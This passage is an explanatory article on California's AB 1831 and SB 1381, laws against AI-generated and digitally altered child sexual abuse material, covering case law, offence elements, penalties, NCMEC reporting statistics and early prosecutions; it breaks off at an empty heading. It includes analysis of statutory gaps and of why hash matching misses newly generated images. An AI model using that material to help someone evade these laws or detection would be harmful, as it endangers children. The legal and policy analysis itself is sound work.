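# California's 2024 law against AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AB 1831)

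## Why could California prosecutors not charge these cases before 2025?

Assembly Bill 1831 (AB 1831) is a California law that extends the state's child pornography statutes to digitally altered and AI-generated images. Marc Berman, a Democratic Assembly member from Menlo Park, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2024. It took effect on 1 January 2025 alongside SB 1381, a bill by State Senator Aisha Wahab; neither could operate without the other. Erik Nasarenko, the District Attorney of Ventura County, was AB 1831's most active promoter outside the Legislature. His office said it was receiving AI-generated images of child abuse that no state law let it prosecute. The office sometimes overstated this, but it was largely true because of the wording of a 1989 statute and a 2011 court decision on how to read it.

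Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a child. The sections of California's Penal Code that cover it are still known by an older name, child pornography laws. Legislators wrote them with photographs and films of real events in mind. Software has since added two other kinds of image. A morphed image is a photograph of a real, identifiable child, altered so that the child appears to take part in sexual conduct. A wholly synthetic image depicts no actual person. The Star reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* (2024) that police across the United States were pursuing makers of both kinds by late 2024.

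Face-swapping software puts one person's face onto another person's picture, and related apps keep the face but replace the clothed body with a computer-generated nude one. An image generator is a program trained on a very large collection of captioned pictures to link visual patterns with words, so it can produce a new picture from a written description. Deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people, were hard to make when they first appeared online around 2017. *Kids are making deepfakes of each other and laws aren't keeping up* (The Markup, 2025) describes apps that now let schoolchildren make them.

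Even a wholly synthetic image can have some connection to real victims. In *Berman Introduces Legislation to Outlaw Child Sexual Abuse Images Generated by AI*, Berman's office cited a 2023 study by Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found thousands of depictions of known victims in the data used to train AI image generators. Berman relied heavily on this finding. But the old law required an image to depict a real child, and the presence of victims in training data does not show that any particular generated image does.

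### What a state may ban

The First Amendment protects most sexual material, including pornography. The US Supreme Court lets states ban two kinds, for different reasons, and prosecutors must prove different things for each.

One is obscenity. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene only if it meets all three parts of a test. California has its own version in section 311 of the Penal Code, which CalMatters reproduces under *AB 1831* (2024). An average person applying contemporary statewide standards must find that the material appeals to the prurient interest, roughly a morbid or shameful interest in sex. The material must also depict or describe sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The jury judges each part on the work as a whole. Even if material is obscene, the Court held in *Stanley v.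 Georgia* (1969) that a state may not punish someone merely for possessing it in private.

The other is sexual imagery made with real children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that a state may ban such imagery whether or not it is obscene. The Court reasoned that making these pictures requires abusing a child, that the pictures are a permanent record of the abuse, and that circulating them makes the harm worse. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) extended the rule to possession. But the Court also said in *Ferber* that depictions remain protected if they are not obscene and do not reproduce a live performance, and that a filmmaker with a serious purpose could cast an adult who looked younger. Congress later banned realistic images made without any child, and the Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

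### Section 311.11 and the word "personally"

California made possession of child pornography a crime in 1989, in section 311.11. The section listed the materials it was illegal to knowingly possess or control, from film and slides to CD-ROMs and "any other computer-generated image", so the use of a computer did not by itself prevent prosecutors from bringing charges.

The next two phrases of the statute caused the difficulty. Producing the item had to involve "the use of a person under the age of 18 years", and the possessor had to know that it depicted such a person "personally engaging in or simulating sexual conduct". "Simulating" here refers to a real child acting out the conduct without performing it, not to software that simulates a child. In 2004, in a case about a different issue, the California Supreme Court remarked that the statute required real people, actually under 18, in actual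 or simulated sex acts.

A wholly synthetic image does not fit the first of these phrases, because nobody used a child to produce it. Morphed images were harder to classify, because they are made using a real child's photograph and, in an ordinary sense, depict that child.

The courts faced that question in the case of Joseph Gerber. According to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *People v. Gerber* (Elia, 2011), in 2008 Gerber gave his 13-year-old daughter alcohol, marijuana and a powder he called cocaine, and told her that she owed him pictures in return. He photographed her in her underwear while she cried. Police never found those photographs, but in his bedroom they found a USB drive holding pornographic pictures of adult women from the internet, in which he had used Microsoft Paint to replace the women's heads with his daughter's. In June 2009 a jury convicted him on five counts,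 including possession of child pornography, which rested on the altered pictures. The trial court sentenced him to 13 years and four months in prison.

On appeal, the prosecution relied on the word "depicts", arguing that the pictures, with J.'s head in place, portrayed her as the person engaging in the conduct. Gerber replied that this reading made the word "personally" redundant, and the court agreed. Elia reasoned that "personally" ordinarily means "in person" but that the sentence as a whole was ambiguous, so the court turned to its history. The phrase had entered the Penal Code in 1977, long before photo-editing software, in a bill meant to deter the exploitation of minors in pornography. Supporters of the 1989 possession law had likewise talked about materials whose production requires a child. Elia concluded that a real child must have been used in production and must have actually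 engaged in or simulated the conduct shown.

The court also gave a constitutional reason for the same result, since courts interpret statutes to comply with the Constitution where they can. The Supreme Court had never decided whether the First Amendment protects a picture of a child's head on an adult's body. Based on the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Free Speech Coalition*, the court concluded that such pictures were closer to virtual child pornography than to real child pornography, because making them does not necessarily involve sexually exploiting a child. It found the images repugnant but held that "mere possession of them remains protected by the First Amendment".

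Gerber's convictions for giving his daughter marijuana and for annoying or molesting a child stood, and prosecutors could retry two other drug counts that the court reversed over a faulty jury instruction. The holding was also narrower than its later reputation. A footnote left open whether a state could punish someone who *distributes* such images and so invades the child's privacy, or who uses them to commit a sex offense. The bodies in the pictures were also those of adults. If Gerber had pasted his daughter's head onto a picture of another actual child engaging in sexual conduct, the picture would still have met the old statute's requirement of a real minor.

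Even so, possessing a picture like Gerber's was no longer a state crime after 2011, because a published Court of Appeal decision binds trial courts throughout California. The Legislature could change the word "personally" in the statute, but it could not override the opinion's First Amendment ruling.

### The cases in Ventura County

Generative AI turned this rare problem into a recurring one. According to The Star's *AI-generated child pornography is circulating*, Nasarenko received his first tip in December 2023, about artificially created photos of an underage girl engaging in sexual conduct with an adult man. The following month, the Ventura County District Attorney's Office (2024) described two cases that it said had not led to prosecution. One began as a CyberTip, a report of suspected CSAM that reaches police through the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The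 tip concerned an AI-generated YouTube video of a child and an adult, and investigators dropped the case after determining that the video showed no actual people. In the other, sheriff's investigators looking into three people exchanging CSAM found that one was making images on a computer. He admitted to producing them to order and distributing them for money.

In the week of the signing, Nasarenko told KNX News (*AI-generated child porn legal in CA*) that his office had received "eight cases that we wanted to prosecute but could not" in the previous eight months. That period began around February, so the January examples are presumably additional. Eight is few compared with the hundreds of CyberTips the office's investigators review every month, and the count comes from an office that was sponsoring the bill. But it covers only one of California's 58 counties. Some offenders had apparently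 noticed the gap in the law. Terry Dobrosky, an investigator for the office who worked undercover in chat rooms, told KCLU (*Ventura County teen victimized by AI online sexual images*, 2024) that people there traded information about which states' laws had loopholes.

Kaylin Hayman, a Ventura County teenager who had acted in the Disney Channel series *Just Roll with It*, was the public face of the campaign. The FBI called her family to say that a man had pictures with her face on someone else's body. The man was James Smelko of Pittsburgh. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Recidivist Sex Offender Sentenced for Possessing Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describes pictures that superimposed the faces of several child actors onto nude bodies and bodies engaged in sex acts. While awaiting trial, Smelko accessed such images again, and court-ordered monitoring software on his phone detected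 it. Hayman testified against him in federal court in November 2023. The jury convicted him of one count of possessing child pornography and one count of accessing it with intent to view. The judge later sentenced him to 14 years and seven months.

Hayman, by then 16, told her story to the Assembly's Public Safety Committee on 9 April 2024. "It truly gives the feeling of being alone," she said of such cases (Ventura County District Attorney's Office, *Assembly Bill 1831 Successfully Clears Public Safety Committee*, 2024). She added that they happen to ordinary children as well as those in the public eye.

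Her case shows what the old law left out, but it is an awkward example of a case that the old law kept California from prosecuting. After the signing, the Ventura County District Attorney's Office, in *Legislation Outlawing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Signed into Law* (2024), repeated that the images "were not punishable under California law". Given *Gerber*, that is right about the images. But Smelko kept them at home in Pennsylvania, where California would have had trouble charging him with possession however the Legislature had worded section 311.11. The Justice Department also describes digital superimposition, which Gerber did with Paint, and does not mention AI.

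### How wide the gap was

Some of the conduct the office called unprosecutable was already a crime. Section 311.2(a) of the Penal Code made it an offense to distribute obscene matter, or to produce or possess it with intent to distribute, regardless of who or what it depicted. By the office's own description, the man who sold images to order had made and distributed obscene pictures, so he could apparently have been charged under 311.2(a), but a first offense would have been a misdemeanor. The felony of selling obscene matter depicting a minor also required that a person under 18 "personally" engage in the conduct. Prosecutors probably lacked a charge that matched the seriousness of what he had admitted.

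Federal law reached further than California's. According to the findings in AB 1831, it already prohibited obscene depictions of child sexual abuse made without a real child, and Smelko's conviction shows that federal prosecutors also handled morphed images. But this helped a county prosecutor only if a US Attorney took the case. In a statement that Berman's office published in *California Criminalizes AI-Enabled Child Sexual Abuse*, Michelle DeLaune, the head of NCMEC, said one reason she supported the bill was that states bring many of the prosecutions for child sexual exploitation.

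The Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 1831* (2024), quotes District Attorney Nasarenko's letter of support, which divides AI-generated CSAM into obscene images of fictitious children and images using a real child's face or body. For the second kind, the letter says "current law already prohibits CSAM when the matter depicts an identifiable child". This contradicts what Nasarenko had told KCLU in April, that putting a real face on sexual images "is not prosecutable" in California, and *Gerber* supports his April statement. The letter cites *Ferber* and *Osborne*, but those cases concern what a state may ban and are no evidence that California had banned these images. Nasarenko may have meant distribution, which *Gerber* left open as a constitutional matter. But the state's distribution offenses for non-obscene material used the same word, "personally", and Elia had relied on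 the principle that similar phrases in related statutes have the same meaning.

California law did have a gap, mainly for possession. Before 2025, a Californian could possess wholly synthetic images, or morphed images built on adult bodies, without committing a state crime. Distributing them was a minor offense if a jury found them obscene. Otherwise, it was very likely not an offense under these statutes.

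Colorado's law had a similar gap. On 13 October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court, in *In re People of Int. of S.G.H* (2025), ordered the dismissal of six counts of sexual exploitation of a child against a boy who was 14 when the case began. Prosecutors alleged that in 2023 he had used an AI tool to make three classmates appear nude, combining their real faces and bodies with generated body parts. Colorado's statute then covered photographs, videos and other "digitally reproduced visual material" depicting a child. The court held that reproducing something implies copying it faithfully, and that these images were fabricated. It added that the legislators who put "digitally" in the definition in 1998 could hardly have had generative AI in mind. Colorado had amended its law earlier in 2025, too late for this case, and the court rejected the prosecution's argument that the amendment only clarified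 what was already illegal.

The two courts reached similar results under statutes with quite different wording, which suggests that the problem was the statutes' age more than anything peculiar to California's drafting. The Colorado court decided the case on the statute alone and did not reach the boy's First Amendment argument, so Colorado's legislature only had to fix a definition. California's legislature also had to deal with the constitutional holding in *Gerber*.

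### The bill's passage

Berman introduced AB 1831 on 12 January 2024, crediting Nasarenko with first raising the issue. Nasarenko's office co-sponsored it with the California District Attorneys Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the children's media group Common Sense Media and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law. Police and sheriffs' groups, Microsoft, the trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also backed it. ACLU California Action opposed the bill as it then stood, on free-speech grounds. The Assembly passed it 71 to 0.

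SB 933, a bill by Senate Public Safety Committee chair Wahab, would have added AI-generated images to the lists of computer-generated media in the existing offenses and required the state Department of Justice to collect statistics on AI-related violations (text reproduced by CalMatters, *SB 933*, 2024). The obstacle to prosecution was the word "personally" rather than these lists, and SB 933 left that word in the distribution offenses. A court following *Gerber* would have had little reason to read it differently for AI-generated images. The bill died in committee on 15 August 2024.

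AB 1831 added separate language for images of what only appears to be a child. The Legislature gave it final approval on 31 August, and Newsom signed it four weeks later. Wahab's SB 1381 contains the other half of the changes.

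## What do AB 1831 and SB 1381 make a crime?

The two laws amend eight sections of the Penal Code, four each. AB 1831 changes the definitions in section 311, the main distribution offenses in 311.2, the possession offense in 311.11, and the additional fine in 311.12 of up to $2,000 for using a government-owned computer, network or other public property to commit one of these crimes. SB 1381 changes an overlapping distribution offense in 311.1, the duplication and exchange offense in 311.3, the ban on using minors in production in 311.4, and the forfeiture procedure in 312.3. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted texts in *California AB 1831 (Child Pornography Crimes)* (2024) and *California SB 1381 (Crimes: child pornography)* (2024).

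This wording is still in force. Counsel Stack's *California § 311.11* (2026), a page in a legal database, lists AB 1831 as the latest amendment to the possession offense. In April 2026, the Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1276* (2026) restated sections 311.1 to 311.4 as the 2024 laws had left them. State Senator Susan Rubio's bill, SB 1276, will widen section 311.3. It became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1276* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027 because it is not an urgency bill.

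AB 1831 defines artificial intelligence as an engineered or machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" affecting physical or virtual environments. That covers image generators and much other software. The outcome of a case will seldom depend on this definition, because the new provisions cover "digitally altered" matter as well as AI-generated matter. The Legislature did not define "digitally altered", but in ordinary usage the term includes a face pasted on with Microsoft Paint, as in *Gerber*. A picture rendered from scratch in 3D-modeling software is harder to classify, since it is neither obviously altered nor made by AI.

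### The real-child offense and the obscenity offense

In section 311.11, which covers possession, the Legislature kept the old offense as paragraph (a)(1) and added a new one as paragraph (a)(2).

Paragraph (a)(1) requires an actual person under 18 but no proof of obscenity. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly possessed or controlled the material, that a child was used in producing it, and that the defendant knew it depicts a child "personally" engaging in or simulating sexual conduct. The Legislature added digitally altered and AI-generated matter to the paragraph's list of media but kept the words that the court had interpreted in *Gerber*.

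Paragraph (a)(2) covers material showing what only appears to be a person under 18, if the material is obscene under the three-part *Miller* test. It omits the word "personally" and the clause about using a child. In its analysis of an earlier draft, the Senate Committee on Public Safety explained that the bill's author had dropped "personally" from the obscenity provisions so that they could apply to a virtual person. The provisions on non-obscene material kept the old language because they still concerned actual minors.

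Subdivision (a)(2) almost certainly covers AI-generated images only if they are obscene, but it is loosely drafted. The defendant must know either that the matter is obscene and seems to show someone under 18, *or* that it contains altered or AI-generated data depicting such a person. Read quickly, the "or" seems to exempt AI-generated images from the obscenity requirement. However, subdivision (d) waives proof of obscenity only for (a)(1), and the Legislature described the artificial images it wanted to prohibit as ones "that are obscene" in its findings.

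Section 311 defines "knowingly" as aware of the character of the matter. California's model jury instruction on distribution, the Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 1141. Distributing Obscene Matter Showing Sexual Conduct by a Minor* (2025), requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant knew the obscene nature of the material, but not that the defendant knew it met the legal definition. Courts will probably apply the same rule to (a)(2), although its words "knowing that the matter is obscene" could support a stricter one. The Council's possession instruction, *CALCRIM No. 1145. Possession of Matter Depicting Minor Engaged in Sexual Conduct* (2025), dates from 2019 and covers only the real-child offense.

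Prosecutors can also use the obscenity offense in (a)(2) when nobody can establish where a picture came from, because the picture's origin doesn't matter as long as the picture is obscene. Under (a)(1), a defendant can claim to have mistaken a real photograph for a generated one, and a jury that believes this cannot find that the defendant knew it depicted an actual child.

Under the Judicial Council's distribution instruction, though, nudity alone does not make material obscene; it must depict sexual activity and meet the full obscenity test. Both possession offenses require "sexual conduct", which also does not cover every nude picture. Section 311.4 defines it as a range of actual or simulated acts, including exhibiting the genitals or the pubic or rectal area "for the purpose of sexual stimulation of the viewer". A fake nude of a classmate may therefore fall outside the obscenity offense,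 depending on what it shows.

Some rules make the prosecution's task easier. If the material is designed for a "clearly defined deviant" sexual group, the jury considers its prurient appeal to that group rather than to the average person. In deciding whether the material has serious value, jurors may consider that the defendant knew it depicted persons under 16. Neither side has to call an expert on obscenity.

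### Distribution, penalties and exemptions

Section 311.2 has a similar structure and covers distribution, including producing or possessing material with intent to distribute it. Every offense in the table requires that the defendant knew the character of the material.

| Conduct | Proof if it depicts a real person under 18 | Proof if the person only appears to be under 18 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
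| Possession, § 311.11(a) | Use of a child in production; no proof of obscenity | Obscenity | Felony: state prison, or up to 1 year in county jail, or a fine of up to $2,500, or custody and fine |
| Distribution to adults, § 311.2(c) | No proof of obscenity | Obscenity, and an altered or AI-generated depiction | Up to 1 year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both; or state prison. Felony after a prior conviction under this subdivision |
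| Distribution to minors, § 311.2(d) | No proof of obscenity | Obscenity, and an altered or AI-generated depiction | Felony |
| Commercial distribution, § 311.2(b) | Obscenity | Obscenity, and an altered or AI-generated depiction | Felony: 2, 3 or 6 years in state prison, a fine of up to $100,000, or both |
| Duplication or exchange, § 311.3 | No proof of obscenity | No provision | Up to 1 year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both; state prison after a prior conviction under these laws |

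The commercial offense requires obscenity even when the material depicts a real child. Sellers of non-obscene material still commit the ordinary distribution offenses, which apply with or without payment.

A possessor with an earlier conviction under section 311.11, or for any crime that requires sex offender registration, faces two, four or six years in prison. Subdivision (c) sets a separate range of 16 months, two years or five years, though a judge may instead impose county jail or a fine. This range applies to material portraying sexual sadism or masochism involving a person under 18, and to collections of more than 600 illegal images if at least ten involve a prepubescent minor or a minor under 12. A picture counts as one image and a video as 50, so thirteen videos are enough to pass 600. The size of a collection matters because possessing several items at the same time and place is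 one offense, as the Judicial Council notes in its possession instruction.

AI-generated images count toward the 600-image threshold because every image that violates subdivision (a) counts. But the Legislature did not include the phrase "what appears to be" in the requirement for ten images of younger children or in the clause on sadism and masochism, so a wholly synthetic collection of any size probably cannot trigger the higher range.

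Sections 311.1, 311.2 and 311.3 exempt police and prosecutors working on criminal cases, legitimate medical, scientific or educational activities, and lawful conduct between spouses. Section 311.11 lacks these exemptions. It exempts films rated by the Motion Picture Association of America, certain commercial telephone messages and, under (a)(1) only, drawings, figurines and statues. Section 311.8 provides a defense for acts in aid of legitimate scientific or educational purposes, which probably covers much of what section 311.11 leaves out. Still, a researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce illegal material has less explicit protection for keeping the results than for showing them to a colleague.

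### Four files on one computer

Suppose police search a computer and find four files that the owner has never shared. One is a morphed image that puts a real child's face on an adult's body. The others are a wholly synthetic photorealistic image of a child, an unaltered photograph of an adult who looks younger than 18, and a scan of a hand-drawn picture of an imaginary child. All four show sexual conduct as the statute defines it.

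The Legislature wrote (a)(2) for wholly synthetic images, and possessing one is a felony if it is obscene. If it isn't, possession is very likely lawful under these sections. A prosecutor might argue that the real-child offense applies because the generator was trained on photographs of real children, so producing the image involved their "use". The Legislature condemned AI-generated CSAM partly for that reason in its findings. But the owner would also have to know that the image depicted an actual person under 18, and a wholly synthetic image depicts no actual person. The argument would also make the obscenity offense largely redundant.

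The photograph of the adult cannot support a charge that requires a real child. But (a)(2) depends on what the picture appears to show, and it contains no defense for a possessor who proves that the model was 25. If a jury found the photograph obscene, possessing it could be a felony. Sending it to another adult would be a lesser crime, because the new clauses in section 311.2 require a digitally altered or AI-generated depiction. An unaltered photograph falls only under the general ban on distributing obscene matter, and a first offense under that ban is a misdemeanor.

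Subdivision (d) exempts the drawing from (a)(1) but not from (a)(2). Section 311 includes drawings in its definition of "matter", so possessing an obscene drawing can be a felony. A defendant could still argue that a stylized cartoon figure does not "appear to be a person" of any age. Scanning a hand-drawn picture is also not clearly digital alteration, so the felony distribution clauses are again harder to use than the possession offense.

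The morphed image is the hardest of the four cases. If it is obscene, (a)(2) should cover it, because it contains digitally altered data and a person with a child's face will usually appear to be a child, even if the body is an adult's. If it is not obscene, only (a)(1) could apply, and that provision keeps its old language about the "use" of a child who "personally" engages in the conduct.

A prosecutor would argue that the Legislature changed the result anyway, so that using a child's photograph now counts as using the child. The Legislature added digitally altered matter to (a)(1) and declared in its findings that CSAM incorporating an image of a real child "in any manner" has no First Amendment protection. The Ventura County District Attorney also told senators that the bill would clarify that morphed CSAM is unlawful even when someone makes it with AI.

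The defense seems to have the better argument. *Gerber* had already given these words a narrow meaning, and the committee's analysis discussed the case in detail. Legislators then left "personally" out of the new possession offense and kept it in the old one. Their reference to digitally altered matter still has an effect under the narrow reading, because it covers a photograph of real abuse edited or run through an AI program. A finding about what the Constitution permits also doesn't create a crime. Unless AB 1831 displaced *Gerber*, trial courts must follow its reading of (a)(1), so privately possessing a non-obscene morphed image like this one is probably still not a crime under section 311.11.

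### What SB 1381 adds

The law treats sharing such an image differently, partly because of section 311.3, which covers what California calls sexual exploitation of a child. A person commits this offense by knowingly developing, duplicating, printing or exchanging material that depicts a person under 18 "engaged in an act of sexual conduct". SB 1381 extended the offense to digitally altered and AI-generated matter. Prosecutors do not have to prove obscenity, and the section does not contain the word "personally" or a clause about using a child in production. A first offense is a misdemeanor, but the Senate Committee on Public Safety noted in 2026 that a conviction requires sex offender registration.

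Someone who trades a non-obscene morphed image would therefore find it harder to rely on *Gerber*. The defendant could answer that related statutes should have the same meaning, as the *Gerber* court reasoned. In a 1987 decision that the Senate Committee on Public Safety quotes, a California court said that section 311.3 protects children from sexual abuse and from invasion of their privacy. That supports the prosecution, because a morphed image can invade a child's privacy. But the court also described children whom adults had first exploited "by the original performance of these acts", which supports the defendant. Section 311.3 did not contain the word "personally" before 2025 either, so the old law on exchanging morphed images may have been somewhat stronger than prosecutors assumed.

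Prosecutors may have another charge for morphed images that someone has distributed. *SB 1276* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that section 647 makes it a crime to create and distribute a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person. The distributor must know, or have reason to know, that distributing the image will cause serious emotional distress, and the person depicted must suffer that distress. The crime does not depend on the victim's age or on whether the image is obscene.

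From January 2027, SB 1276 will extend section 311.3 to anyone who downloads, streams or electronically accesses the material, and will expressly require that the person know it depicts someone under 18. Minors accused only of viewing will be exempt. The Legislature did not add "what appears to be" to this section, so it still does not clearly cover wholly synthetic images.

SB 1381 also rewrote section 311.1, which covers much of the same distribution of obscene matter as section 311.2 and allows a misdemeanor or felony sentence. The bill removed the word "personally" from the section and added altered or AI-generated depictions of apparent minors.

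Section 311.4 makes it a felony to use, persuade or coerce a real minor to pose or model for material involving sexual conduct by a minor, and that material can now be digitally altered or AI-generated. If the purpose is commercial, the sentence is three, six or eight years. Posting the material online to get others to trade for it counts as a commercial purpose even without profit, according to a 2002 California Supreme Court decision cited by the Judicial Council of California. The section seems to cover an adult who gets a child to pose for a photograph intended for sexual alteration. It fits much less well when someone copies an existing school portrait, because that person did not get the child to pose.

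Section 312.3 lets prosecutors and other government lawyers ask a court to order the forfeiture and destruction of material in an agency's possession. They do not need a conviction, and they can use the procedure for found property or after a case is dismissed. They must notify anyone who may have a property interest in the material, who then has 30 days to file a claim. They must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the material qualifies for forfeiture. Lawful possession for legitimate scientific or educational purposes is a defense.

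SB 1381 expanded this section's definition of "matter" to include altered and AI-generated material and dropped "personally" from the test. But the material must still depict "a person under 18 years of age". The same bill uses that phrase in section 311.1 alongside a separate clause for what "appears to be" such a person, which suggests that the phrase alone does not cover an imaginary child. If so, this procedure would not let a court order the destruction of a wholly synthetic image, even one that is illegal to possess.

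### Private creation and AI companies

Neither law creates a general offense of making an image for oneself. Sections 311.1 and 311.2 cover producing and preparing material, but only with intent to distribute, exhibit or exchange it, and the Judicial Council's distribution instruction excludes possession for personal use. However, someone who generates an image and keeps it possesses it, so (a)(2) applies if the image is obscene. Section 311.3 requires no intent to share, and its term "develops" could in theory cover generating an image, but its exemption for employees of commercial film developers suggests that legislators were thinking of processing film.

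Companies can commit these crimes, since section 311 defines "person" to include corporations and other legal entities. But neither law makes it a crime to build, train or host an image generator. A company would have to commit one of the listed acts, such as possessing or distributing the material, and know the material's character. A host that is unaware of what its users have stored does not meet the knowledge requirement, but one that identifies particular illegal files and chooses to keep them is much more likely to be liable. When an automated service creates an image on request, its operator arguably "produces" and "distributes" it, but it would be difficult to prove that the operator knew the image's character.

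The statutory lists of media include computer software, so a prosecutor might argue that it is illegal to possess a model tuned to generate CSAM. But the material must depict a person or an apparent person, and a model file depicts nothing until someone runs it.

A developer that knowingly keeps photographs of real abuse in a training dataset possesses them under (a)(1), as it would have before 2025. According to the Assembly committee, Amazon's AI services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about potential CSAM detected in AI training datasets. Sections 311.1 and 311.2 expressly protect telephone companies that carry illegal messages, but the Legislature included no comparable protection for AI developers or cloud hosts.

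## How has the law been enforced?

Prosecutions under these sections often start with a report from a technology company. Federal law requires US companies to tell NCMEC about suspected CSAM once they become aware of it on their services. Members of the public can report it too, but they sent only about 170,000 of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received through its CyberTipline in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

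Analysts at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children label the reported files with details such as the children's apparent ages, and try to work out where the user was. If a report points to a particular state, they make it available to Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are regional police teams that specialize in these cases, and to other agencies. Detectives then trace the account to a person and an address, obtain a search warrant and examine the person's devices. The district attorney bases the charges largely on what is found on those devices, which may have little to do with the original report.

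Many reports lack the details needed to follow up. If NCMEC cannot tell which state a report belongs to, it goes to federal agencies, and a county task force may never work on it. NCMEC lists twelve companies that gave too little information to identify a jurisdiction in more than half of their 2025 reports. Four of them are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC says Amazon's and X.AI's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

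AI-generated CSAM is also hard to detect. Companies can find known CSAM by hash matching, in which software computes a number from each file and compares it with numbers computed from images that analysts have confirmed as CSAM. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, explains that an exact hash changes if someone alters a single pixel, while "perceptual" hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA tolerate small edits. Neither kind is designed to recognize a newly generated image. And if someone runs the generator on a home computer, no company sees the image unless that person uploads it. California created the obscenity offense largely for this material, so the reporting system is weakest where the new law adds the most. Companies do catch some of it, including the YouTube video that Ventura County investigators had to drop before the law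 changed.

### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC began tracking reports connected with generative AI in January 2023. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports for that year, 67,000 for 2024 and about 1.5 million for 2025. A Santa Barbara Independent article about one of the California prosecutions presents all three figures as counts of reports of AI-generated CSAM. The breakdown in NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that this is badly misleading for 2025.

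| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports (rounded down) |
|---|---|
| Potential CSAM in AI training data, reported by Amazon AI Services | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in AI training data, reported by others | 12,000 |
| Users altering or otherwise engaging with a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and adding a text prompt | 30,000 |
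| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |
| A connection with AI, but too little information to say what kind | 133,000 |

Nearly three quarters of the total therefore came from companies screening training data. Amazon's reports gave police nothing to act on and apparently did not involve AI-generated images. According to a post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, each of the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of the year flagged a match with known CSAM of real victims, and Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated. A company spokesperson says in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) that Amazon deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

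NAAG gives a 2025 figure of 400,000, apparently by leaving Amazon out. On that basis reports rose about sixfold in a year, which is still a steep increase. (The other categories in the table add up to only about 330,000. Rounding probably explains part of the difference.)

NCMEC attributes more than 182,000 reports to offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This figure matches the sum of the table's three categories of user conduct, and four fifths of these reports involve people putting an existing CSAM file through an AI tool. Where the file shows a real child, possessing it was a crime in California long before 2025, regardless of what the user wanted the tool to do. Google's reports for 2024 fit this pattern. NAAG quotes the company as saying it found over 600 instances of apparent CSAM that users had uploaded as prompts, all through hash matching.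 The category closest to the new possession offense, users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, has about 7,000 reports, or half of one percent of the headline number.

The count for that category is probably too low. Some of the 133,000 unexplained reports may belong in it, and companies are poor at recognizing synthetic images. They marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. None of these figures is specific to California, and NCMEC traced only 9% of all 2025 CyberTipline reports to the United States.

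### Darrin Bell and mixed collections

On 15 January 2025, two weeks after the law took effect, Sacramento County sheriff's investigators searched the home of Darrin Bell, who won the 2019 Pulitzer Prize for editorial cartooning, and arrested him. The case began with a tip from NCMEC that someone had uploaded 18 files of CSAM, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *California comic strip creator Darrin Bell arrested in Sacramento*. Investigators said they then linked 134 videos to an account that Bell owned and controlled, and also recovered computer-generated or AI material. They did not know whether he had made or received that material.

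The arrest became known as the first under the new law. However, Groves reports in *Pulitzer Prize-winning cartoonist Darrin Bell arrested for AI child porn* that the sheriff's office called it only the first such arrest by its own regional task force, and Berman said only that it was the first he had heard of.

Sergeant Amar Gandhi, the sheriff's spokesman, told the same reporter that "prior to Jan. 1, none of those were illegal". This could be true of wholly synthetic images, but not of recordings of real children. Straight Arrow's *Pulitzer Prize-winning cartoonist arrested in Calif. on child pornography charges* noted that it was unclear at the time of the arrest which files were synthetic and which showed real children.

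The charges suggest that prosecutors believed many of the children were real. The Daily Cartoonist's *A Darrin Bell Update* (2025) quotes the first complaint, which cited section 311.11(a) and alleged more than 600 illegal images, at least ten of them involving a prepubescent minor or a child under 12. Since each video counts as 50 images, 134 illegal videos would count as 6,700 images. The ten images of younger children probably must show real children, so prosecutors would have had difficulty making this allegation about a purely synthetic collection.

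The Daily Cartoonist's *Darrin Bell Released From Jail; Charges Added* (2025), drawing on local reports, says the prosecutor alleged at a hearing on 23 January that Bell's computers held thousands of images, some of infants and toddlers, and others that appeared to be AI-generated. An amended complaint added allegations of possession on 17 and 18 June 2024. Those dates came before the new law, so only the older offense, which covers images of real children, could support the added allegations. The allegation for the day of the arrest could also cover AI images, including any that Bell had obtained earlier and still had, because possession continues as long as a person keeps the file.

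Bell pleaded not guilty. The judge released him with GPS monitoring and set the next court date for 4 February 2025. The claims against him are allegations from the first weeks of the case.

A case like this shows little about what the new offense adds. Prosecutors can charge recordings of real abuse under the 1989 law, and after *Ferber* and *Osborne* the defendant has little First Amendment defense to that charge. AI images on the same computer may not add a count, since possessing several items at the same time and place is a single offense. They help prosecutors mainly as a fallback, if the jury doubts that a particular file shows a real child.

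### Cases closer to the new offense

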